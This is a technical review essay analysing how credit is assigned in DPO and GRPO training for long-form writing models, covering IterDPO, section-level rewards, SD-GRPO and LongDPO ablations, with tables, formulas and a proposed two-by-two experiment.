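*LongWriter-V* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took some of its labels from people. Its model writes long texts about images, including lecture scripts with one passage for each slide. Ten students checked scripts in their own subjects and corrected passages that did not match the slide, factual errors, omissions, repetition and poor links between sentences. This took a week, cost about $1,000 and produced 72 usable scripts.

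To get more training out of so few scripts, the team's method, IterDPO, makes one pair for every page. Pair $i$ sets the corrected script up to page $i$ against the original script up to page $i$. If $M_i$ is the DPO margin for that pair, the loss for a script of $N$ pages is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(M_i).$$

The 72 scripts yielded 1,477 pairs, about 20 each.

Because every pair starts at page 1, the first page of a 20-page script appears in all 20 pairs, while page 20 appears in only one. At the start of training, when all margins are zero, page 1 therefore gets 20 times the weight of page 20. Longer pairs may also reach large margins sooner, which would further reduce the weight of the last pages. The model probably learns more from corrections near the beginning of a script than from those near the end.

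Within a pair, every page gets the same weight, so the local credit comes mainly from the corrections. Where a student did not change the wording, the upward and downward pushes largely cancel, as in Cheng and colleagues' refined pairs. If the first three pages needed no correction, the first three pairs each contain two identical texts, and the model learns nothing from them.

The finished 7B model outscored GPT-4o on a benchmark of 120 image-based writing tasks that the team built. This result does not isolate the effect of IterDPO, because the model had also learned from thousands of long examples, and nearly half of its preference pairs came from complete responses that GPT-4o had scored for length and quality.

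### How one section's reward enters another section's update

The kind of online training used for *LongWriter-Zero* gives every token in a text the same credit. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects the separate sections of a report.

The simplest form of policy-gradient training raises the log-probability of a sampled text in proportion to its reward $R$. Since log-probabilities add up over the $T$ sections of a text, the update splits into one term per section. For section $t$, the term is

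$$\hat g_t=R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the section and $s_t$ is the request plus everything written before it. Now suppose that $R$ is the sum of separate section rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$. Write $R_{-t}$ for the total reward of all sections except $t$. Then

$$\hat g_t=(r_t+R_{-t})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Xu and colleagues call $R_{-t}$ cross-segment interference. Suppose the four sections of a report have rewards of +1, +1, −2 and +1, relative to the average. The total is +1, so training makes all four sections more probable, including the bad third one. Training each section on only its own reward would make the third less probable.

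If section rewards are independent and equally variable, $R_{-t}$ has $T-1$ times the variance of $r_t$, so a section's own quality accounts for only $1/T$ of the variation in its training signal. For ten sections this is 10%, the square of the $1/\sqrt{10}$ correlation in the earlier calculation about verdicts and sections.

Xu and colleagues add that the problem gets worse when sections tend to be good or bad together, because the variance of the total then grows with $T^2$ instead of $T$. But GRPO, the algorithm they use, divides rewards by their standard deviation. If all sections of a text were equally good or bad, the rescaled total would give each one the right credit. Correlation between sections should therefore make whole-text rewards more accurate.

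A more serious difficulty is that section $t$ is responsible for some of $R_{-t}$. The model wrote the earlier sections before section $t$, so their rewards only add noise, which averages out to zero over many samples. But section $t$ may have made the later sections better or worse. If a witness introduced in section 2 makes section 6 convincing, part of the reward for section 6 should be credited to section 2. Many reinforcement learning methods therefore drop the earlier rewards and keep the later ones, whereas the method that Xu and colleagues propose drops both.

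### A separate reward for each section

Short-horizon process supervision trains the model on one section at a time. The model receives a research question, a complete outline, the title of the section to write and the text of all preceding sections. It writes eight versions of the section, averaging about 1,500 tokens each. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives each version three ratings from 0 to 5, for keeping to its title, following coherently from the preceding text and helping to answer the question. The average of the three ratings is the reward, and GRPO compares the rewards of the eight versions. All eight share the same preceding text, so differences in reward reflect only the new section.

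During training, the preceding sections come from reference reports, but in use the model has to continue its own writing. It therefore gets no practice during training in recovering from a weak or mistaken earlier section.

The main baseline also uses GRPO, but gives each complete report one overall score for usability, relevance and fluency. Another version grades each section with a single overall score instead of the three criteria, which helps separate the effect of grading smaller units from the effect of asking the judge better questions.

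| Score on Deep Research Bench | Before training | One score per report | One score per section | Three criteria per section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

Grading by section added 1.1 points for the smaller Qwen model, 0.5 for the larger one (32B) and 2.0 for Llama. The three criteria then added another 1.1, 2.4 and 1.6 respectively, so most of the 32B model's advantage over the baseline came from the criteria. Without any training, sampling eight reports and keeping the best gave the smaller Qwen model a score of 34.80, higher than it got from training on one score per report.

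Section rewards also made training steadier. Training on one score per report collapsed after about 80 steps unless the team added a penalty for drift, and even with the penalty it soon stopped improving. Each step took 17% longer with section rewards, but the model needed fewer steps to reach the target score.

The same Gemini model supplied the rewards and scored the final reports, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. With a Qwen model as the judge, the 8B model's lead over the baseline shrank from 2.2 points to 1.2. The 8B model's insight score rose from 22.7 before training to 29.6 after it when Gemini was the judge, but stayed at 31.5 when Qwen was.

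Human readers also slightly favoured the method. For 100 questions, three annotators each ranked reports from the new method, the baseline and the untrained model. The new method ranked above the baseline in 56% of comparisons and above the untrained model in 60%. The published average ranks (1.84, 2.41 and 2.72) suggest a larger lead, but they cannot all be right, because the average ranks of three items must add up to 6. The win rates imply averages of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16.

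### The control for variance

Whole-text rewards could be worse only because they are noisy, in which case more samples would fix them. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained a control that adds up the same section scores, gives every section the total, and draws a larger group of samples to reduce the noise. If noise were the whole problem, the control should match the version that gives each section its own score.

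| Qwen3-8B | Deep Research Bench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 33.42 | 63.7 |
| Section scores added up, total given to every section | 34.16 | 68.8 |
| Each section gets its own score | 35.61 | 70.6 |

The control fell short on both tests, by 1.5 and 1.8 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that variance alone does not explain the weakness of whole-text rewards. The results fit that conclusion, but the effect of local credit varies by benchmark. It accounts for two-thirds of the difference between the first and last rows on Deep Research Bench but only a quarter on WritingBench, where most of the improvement came from section scores even though the model received them as a single total.

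The control's group size is also unclear. The team writes that it increased the group to match the number of sections in a document, but the reports have three to six sections, fewer than the eight versions the main method samples. If the team multiplied the group size by the number of sections, the extra samples would have roughly offset the extra noise. A smaller increase would have left much of that noise.

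The two explanations also overlap in theory. Xu and colleagues grant in an appendix that interference may average to zero, and that both kinds of reward may favour the same solutions when data are unlimited. Interference that averages to zero is a form of variance. The control can therefore show that a certain number of extra samples was not enough, but not that a separate fault would remain no matter how many samples the model had.

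Variation between training runs is also a concern. In another experiment, the team divided documents into 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 segments and trained the 8B model separately on each version. None of the resulting models scored above 67.4 on WritingBench, although the main model, trained with about four sections per report, scored 70.6. If similar set-ups can differ by several points, a gap of 1.8 is weak evidence.

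### SD-GRPO: the same rewards, assigned differently

*SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this more cleanly with image descriptions. Models described three, five or seven unrelated photographs in one output, and a program scored each description by its similarity to a human-written one. The baseline used the average of these scores as the reward for the whole output. SD-GRPO instead gives each description its own advantage, calculated by comparing it with the other descriptions of the same photograph in the group. Both versions use the same scores and number of samples, so only the assignment of credit differs.

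SD-GRPO did better in all 12 comparisons, each averaged over three training runs. With standard GRPO, its lead was 1.2 to 1.5 points for three or five photographs and 2.5 to 2.8 for seven. This is good evidence that local credit helps, and helps more when there are more segments. But a model can also learn a lot from a single reward. Even with unrelated segments, the baseline achieved 80 to 91% of SD-GRPO's improvement over the untrained model. With a variant of GRPO that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, the baseline achieved about half.

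Kim and colleagues also calculate how wrong a shared advantage is. Let $\hat A$ be the advantage of the whole output, $\hat A_s$ the advantage that segment $s$ deserves by itself, and $\eta_s=\hat A-\hat A_s$ the error. Both advantages have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 within the group, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\eta_s^2]=1+1-2\kappa_s=2(1-\kappa_s),$$

where $\kappa_s$ is the correlation between them. For $S$ independent and equally variable segments, $\kappa_s$ is $1/\sqrt S$. The expected squared error is then 1.0 for four segments and 1.24 for seven, as large as the variance of the correct advantage or larger.

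In the update, this error multiplies the summed gradients of all tokens in the segment. The expected squared size of that sum grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens if the tokens' gradients do not tend to oppose each other. The misdirected part of the update, which Kim and colleagues call the cross-segment residual, therefore grows with segment length. They infer that local credit matters most for models that write out long reasoning. However, the same sum also multiplies the correct advantage, so a longer segment enlarges the useful part of the update too. The theorem therefore does not show that longer segments have a lower signal-to-noise ratio.

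The second experiment fits the prediction only loosely. Models answered four questions about a set of charts, either directly or after a short piece of reasoning. SD-GRPO raised scores by 1.0 to 3.2 points when models reasoned first, and changed them by −1.7 to +1.9 points when they answered directly. The reasoning averaged only 21 to 36 tokens per answer, far shorter than a section of an article, and one point is about three of the 272 test questions.

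### When segments depend on each other

In the third experiment, models wrote captions for scientific figures with two to seven parts, such as a diagram of an experiment followed by graphs of its results. The captions for the parts share a context, so Kim and colleagues also tried a blend of the two advantages:

$$\hat A_s^{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,\hat A_s+(1-\alpha)\,\hat A.$$

An $\alpha$ of 1 uses only segment feedback, 0 uses only whole-text feedback, and the main experiments used 0.5. The table gives average scores over three training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

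| How the model gets credit | Score of the complete caption | Average score of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text score for every part | 0.416 | 0.392 |
| Average of the part scores for every part | 0.403 | 0.392 |
| Own score for each part (SD-GRPO) | 0.412 | 0.404 |
| Half and half | 0.420 | 0.404 |

Segment feedback improved the parts but slightly lowered the score of the whole caption. The blend matched segment feedback on the parts and scored best on the whole caption. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Averaging the part scores and sharing the result gave no benefit. In the control that Xu and colleagues trained, however, summed section scores helped on both benchmarks.

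The differences in these scores are small, but when GPT-4o compared the captions directly, it chose the blend over pure segment feedback by a margin of 11 percentage points for the smaller model and 17.5 for the larger one. For fluency, the margins were about 16 and 18 points.

Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 gave almost the same score for the complete caption, so a modest share of whole-text feedback was enough. However, these captions had at most about 1,000 tokens, and each part had a human reference to compare it with. A story has no such references, and its parts depend on each other far more.

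### What section grades leave out

The problem is clearest with plot. Suppose a lively opening chapter scores 4.0 and leads to an ending that scores 3.0, while a slower opening that sets up a mystery scores 3.5 and leads to an ending that scores 4.5. The story with the slower opening is better overall, by 8.0 to 7.0, but its opening gets the lower section grade. If GRPO compared only these two stories, the lively opening would have a segment advantage of +1 and a whole-text advantage of −1, and the slower opening would have the reverse. An equal blend would cancel to zero, and the model would learn nothing about openings. Training would favour the better story only if whole-text feedback had more than half the weight. The scientific captions probably contained few conflicts this sharp, since the blend worked with almost any weight.

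Repetition is easier to handle, because a judge that has the preceding text can detect when section 7 repeats an anecdote from section 2. Short-horizon supervision relies on this. When Xu and colleagues removed the coherence criterion, the 32B model's score dropped from 38.84 to 36.04, the same as with one score per report. Nearly all the benefit of section rewards for that model depended on having the judge consider text outside the section. But the penalty always falls on the later passage, even if the anecdote belongs there and the writer should have cut it from section 2.

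An argument can fail even when every section is relevant and follows smoothly from the one before, for example if the evidence supports only a weaker conclusion than the one stated. Xu and colleagues supply the outline as part of the input, which makes the sections follow the same plan, but training then never rewards the model for finding a better outline. *SuperWriter* does reward this, because it compares plans by the quality of the finished texts.

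Proportion is hard to judge from a single section. An article may spend 1,000 words on a minor exception and 200 on its main claim, and both passages may be excellent. *SuperWriter* addresses this in the plan, which assigns a word count to each paragraph. The model still did not control overall length well, scoring 6.3 on WritingBench's length criteria, compared with 8.6 for another 7B writing model. The paper attributes this to training data that led the model to write too much even for short requests.

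The best number of segments may also reflect this trade-off. The score on Deep Research Bench rose from 34.3 with two segments to 37.0 with six, then fell to about 33 with eight or ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that very small units make the document less coherent, although part of this pattern could come from differences between training runs.

IterDPO takes the whole text into account because every pair starts at page 1 and its annotators could correct a passage in light of earlier ones. A model can also revise its own finished draft, for example by cutting the anecdote from section 2. *R2-Write* (2026) reports that adding process rewards further improved a model that had learned to reflect on its writing and revise it.

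Adding a whole-text reward brings back the difficulty of judging long texts. GPT-4o missed errors in long responses in tests by Huang and colleagues, and a judge with this weakness may also miss the contradictions and repetitions that the whole-text reward is supposed to catch.

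## Whether finer feedback or better text explains the gains

The two LongWriter models scored on average 2.6 and 3.5 points higher for quality with LongDPO than with whole-response DPO. But LongDPO has the judge compare passages instead of complete answers, and it also improves the chosen passages by having the LongWriter model rewrite weak ones with advice from the 70B judge. If the finer comparisons produced the gains, the credit-assignment view is probably right about long-form writing, but if the rewriting did, ordinary DPO on better texts might do just as well.

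Ping and colleagues ran two ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method) that help separate these explanations. One replaces the step-level loss with ordinary DPO, and the other removes the critiques.

### Changing the loss but not the data

In the first ablation, Ping and colleagues trained both models on LongDPO's data with the ordinary loss and tested them on LongGenBench. Comparing these models with the whole-response baseline and full LongDPO lets us split the gain in completion rate into a part due to the data and a part due to the loss.

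| Completion rate | Whole-response DPO | LongDPO's data, ordinary loss | LongDPO's data, step-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongWriter-Llama, 16,000 tokens | 64.99 | 67.89 | 69.38 |
| LongWriter-Llama, 32,000 tokens | 65.24 | 67.79 | 68.35 |
| LongWriter-Qwen, 16,000 tokens | 95.95 | 97.42 | 98.51 |
| LongWriter-Qwen, 32,000 tokens | 82.23 | 83.78 | 84.95 |

Changing the data added 1.5 to 2.9 points and changing the loss added 0.6 to 1.5, so the data account for about two-thirds of the average gain. The split differs for the two measures of how well the models met the prompts' requirements.

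| Average change over the four tests | From the data | From the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| STIC-1 (demands met in the parts written) | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| STIC-2 (all demands met) | +1.2 | +1.0 |

The whole gain on STIC-1 came from the training loss. This fits the credit-assignment view, because feedback on single passages should help most with requirements that concern one part of the text, such as a market visit in week 15.

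All these effects are small, though, and each version seems to come from a single training run. The step-level loss did better in all 12 comparisons, but these involve only two pairs of models, and one lucky run would raise several scores at once. If the loss made no difference, it would still come out ahead for both models about one time in four. Ping and colleagues' preprint also gives a lower completion rate (66.96) for the Llama model at 32,000 tokens. With that figure, the effect of the loss in that test would be −0.8 points instead of +0.6.

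### What the ordinary loss may have compared

Ping and colleagues say both versions used the same training data, but do not explain how they fed pairs of passages to the ordinary loss.

They may have attached the shared beginning to both passages. It would then cancel out of the margin, so the two losses would be the same and the differences in the tables would be noise.

They may instead have joined all the chosen passages into one text and all the rejected passages into another. The ablation would then be a real test of one verdict against several, but the rejected text would make little sense, because each rejected passage continues the chosen passage before it. In the ferry story, the storm scene would be followed by a passage that continues the quarrel. The model might mostly learn to avoid disjointed writing.

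If they had left out the shared beginning altogether, the ordinary loss would have trained the model to answer a request with a passage from the middle of a text. That would have put the ordinary loss at an unfair disadvantage.

Many of LongDPO's pairs probably come from the first layer of the search, where the paired texts have no shared beginning, so the two losses are identical. The ablation may therefore have changed only a minority of the pairs, which would make even a strong effect of step-level feedback look small.

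The effect of LongDPO's data is just as hard to interpret, because the data include rewritten passages as well as up to four pairs per instruction, verdicts on single passages and a filter for contradictions. Some of the gain from the data could therefore come from finer feedback. The second ablation tests the rewriting more directly.

### Removing the critiques

Ping and colleagues trained one version of each model without critiques. For another version, the LongWriter model wrote its own critiques, and everything else was the same as in LongDPO. The table gives average quality scores on LongBench-Write. The last two rows are averages over three thresholds for rewriting.

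| Training | LongWriter-Llama | LongWriter-Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response DPO | 85.66 | 85.07 |
| Step-level, no critiques | 86.27 | 85.12 |
| Step-level, the model's own critiques | 86.96 | 87.20 |
| Step-level, critiques by the 70B model | 88.22 | 88.40 |

Without critiques, step-level training scored only 0.6 and 0.05 points higher than whole-response DPO, about the size of the judge's noise or less. It accounts for roughly a quarter of LongDPO's advantage with the Llama model and almost none with the Qwen model. (Weighting the averages by the number of prompts in each length range raises the Llama figure from 0.6 to 1.2 points and leaves the Qwen figure near zero.)

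The models' own critiques added 0.7 and 2.1 points, and the 70B model's critiques added a further 1.3 and 1.2. The 70B model's critiques did better in all six comparisons at the same threshold, by 0.3 to 2.9 points.

The separate length ranges show the same contrast.

| Change in quality score | Under 500 words | 500 to 2,000 | 2,000 to 4,000 | Over 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: from whole-response to step-level pairs, no critiques | +1.2 | +4.1 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
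| Llama: adding the 70B model's critiques | +2.1 | +1.1 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Qwen: from whole-response to step-level pairs, no critiques | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| Qwen: adding the 70B model's critiques | +4.2 | +3.1 | +2.9 | +3.0 |

Adding critiques raised the score in all eight cases, while step-level pairs alone raised it in four and lowered it in four. If a single verdict becomes less useful as texts get longer, step-level pairs should help most with the longest texts. The Qwen results follow that pattern, but the Llama results show the opposite. Each length range has so few test prompts that neither trend is strong evidence.

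The evidence for the critiques is more convincing, but its eight results are not independent. Each model has only one version without critiques, so a single unlucky run of that version would make the critiques look better in all four ranges. Ping and colleagues also describe this version as tree search "applied alone", so it may have lacked the memory of facts as well.

### How the critiques improve the text

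Under the published formula, the LongWriter model is not given the old passage when it follows the suggestions to write a new one, so the two may share little wording. Cheng and colleagues' refined answers, by contrast, kept most of the original text. Any gain from LongDPO's rewriting is therefore unlikely to come from removing irrelevant differences between the two texts in a pair.

The training pair does not include the suggestions. In the ferry story, DPO makes the rewritten quarrel more probable given only the request and the opening, so the model learns to write unaided what it previously needed advice to write. This can pass on some of the larger model's judgement to the smaller one, even though the smaller model is not trained on any of the larger model's sentences.

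The ablation points to better chosen text from a stronger model, because the training format was the same with both kinds of critique and only the source of the advice changed. But the Qwen model also benefited from its own critiques, which produced 2.1 of the 3.3 points that critiques added in total, compared with 0.7 of 2.0 for the Llama model. Much of the benefit may come from having any specific suggestion to work from. The 70B model still rated the passages in both versions, so it always decided which ones needed rewriting.

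Rewriting more passages did not clearly improve quality, which suggests that better text may not be the whole explanation. When the threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.5 and then 3.0, the model rewrites the same weak passages plus some better ones. The Llama model's average quality fell from 89.57 to 88.28 and then 86.80, while the Qwen model's stayed between 88.26 and 88.54. Repairing the worst passages may bring most of the benefit. Rewriting acceptable ones could even do harm, since LongDPO does not appear to check whether the new passage is better than the old one. The Llama decline could also be variation between training runs.

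Rewriting also widens the gap between the two texts in a pair, because it improves only the chosen one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that preference training on weak data can produce strong gains, since a model can learn from the difference between two texts even if neither is very good. If so, LongDPO's critiques may help by making the contrast clearer, and a worse rejected text might have the same effect. Rewriting both passages in each pair with equally good advice would test this, because it would improve the text without widening the gap.

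*SuperWriter* offers some indirect evidence that good text matters, since fine-tuning on GPT-4o's finished texts improved the model far more than DPO did later. But fine-tuning came first, when the model had more room to improve, so the two gains are not directly comparable.

### The reply that step-level search finds the weak passages

Ping and colleagues attribute the better text to finer feedback. They argue that supervising each step shows exactly where the low-quality steps are, which makes them easier to refine, and that this probably explains how LongDPO obtains high-quality data.

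Suppose the four passages of a story have ratings of 3.5, 2.4, 3.6 and 3.5. The second falls below the threshold of 2.5, so LongDPO rewrites it. The whole story averages 3.25, so a rule based on the average would leave it unchanged. The search also lets the critic compare continuations of the same text. Its advice would probably be less specific if it had to compare two complete stories with different plots.

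This is a good argument for rating passages when preparing the data, but it doesn't show that the training pairs have to be passages too. A researcher could repair the weak passages, join everything into a complete text and use ordinary DPO. Finding weak passages doesn't require a tree search either, since a judge could divide a finished article into sections and rate each one.

The reply also applies poorly to short answers, because when an answer fits into one segment, the search has no weak passage to locate within it. On test prompts under 500 words, adding critiques still raised quality by 2.1 and 4.2 points. Some of this gain may come from what the models learned on longer training examples, but the result suggests that refined text can help even without a search for weak passages.

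### The missing control and a two-by-two experiment

Whole-response DPO on complete texts refined with critiques would separate the explanations. The loss ablation may include a similar control, if Ping and colleagues joined the passages into complete texts, but they report only LongGenBench scores for those models. Scoring the same two models for quality on LongBench-Write would be an easy first step.

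A proper test would cross the two factors. Three of the four combinations already have quality scores (Llama first, then Qwen).

| | Unrefined chosen text | Chosen text refined with 70B critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full-response pairs | 85.66 / 85.07 | No score |
| Step-level pairs | 86.27 / 85.12 | 88.22 / 88.40 |

The top left cell is less certain than it looks, because Bai and colleagues improved quality with such pairs, though only on Chinese prompts.

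Filling the empty cell in two ways would be useful. In one, the judge rates each passage and the model rewrites the weak ones before the passages are joined. In the other, the critic reads the complete text and gives general advice, and the model rewrites all of it. The explanations predict different scores for the two versions.

| Source of the gains | Full pairs, weak passages rewritten | Full pairs, rewritten from general advice |
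|---|---|---|
| Better chosen text | About 88 | About 88, if the new text is equally good |
| Finding the passages to repair | About 88 | Clearly lower |
| Step-level comparisons during training | About 85 to 86 | About 85 to 86 |

If finer feedback alone explained the gains, step-level pairs should also help when the text is unrefined, but the existing scores show little sign of that. A more plausible version of this explanation is that refinement helps only when the training pair isolates the refined passage. Scores of about 85 to 86 for full-response training on refined text, the empty cell, would be strong evidence for this, because the same refinements would not have helped there.

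The experiment should use only requests that need several passages, since a full-response pair and a step-level pair are the same when the response has only one. The model should rewrite a weak passage before it writes the next one, so that the joined text still makes sense. It should also write each rejected text as one continuous answer, so that full-response training doesn't just teach it to avoid badly joined passages. Because long pairs can saturate the loss sooner, each format should have its own value of $\beta$.

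The experiment would also need repeated training runs. Across the three thresholds, the Llama model's average quality had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If all of that is variation between runs, five runs per cell would give a standard error of about 0.9 for the difference between two cells. The more important comparison is between the gain from refinement with full-response pairs and the gain with step-level pairs. It involves all four cells and has a standard error of about 1.2, so a true difference of 2.5 points would be barely detectable. Ten runs per cell would reduce that standard error to 0.9.

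No published study appears to have run this experiment or reproduced LongDPO independently. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) has a useful design for part of it. To isolate the effect of supervising steps, it compares its step-level method with an ordinary DPO baseline trained on the same prompts with the same sampling settings. But its tasks are reasoning problems, and it labels complete solutions by whether they are correct, which would not work for an essay. Xu and colleagues tested long-form reports with their variance control, but they deliberately left out DPO.
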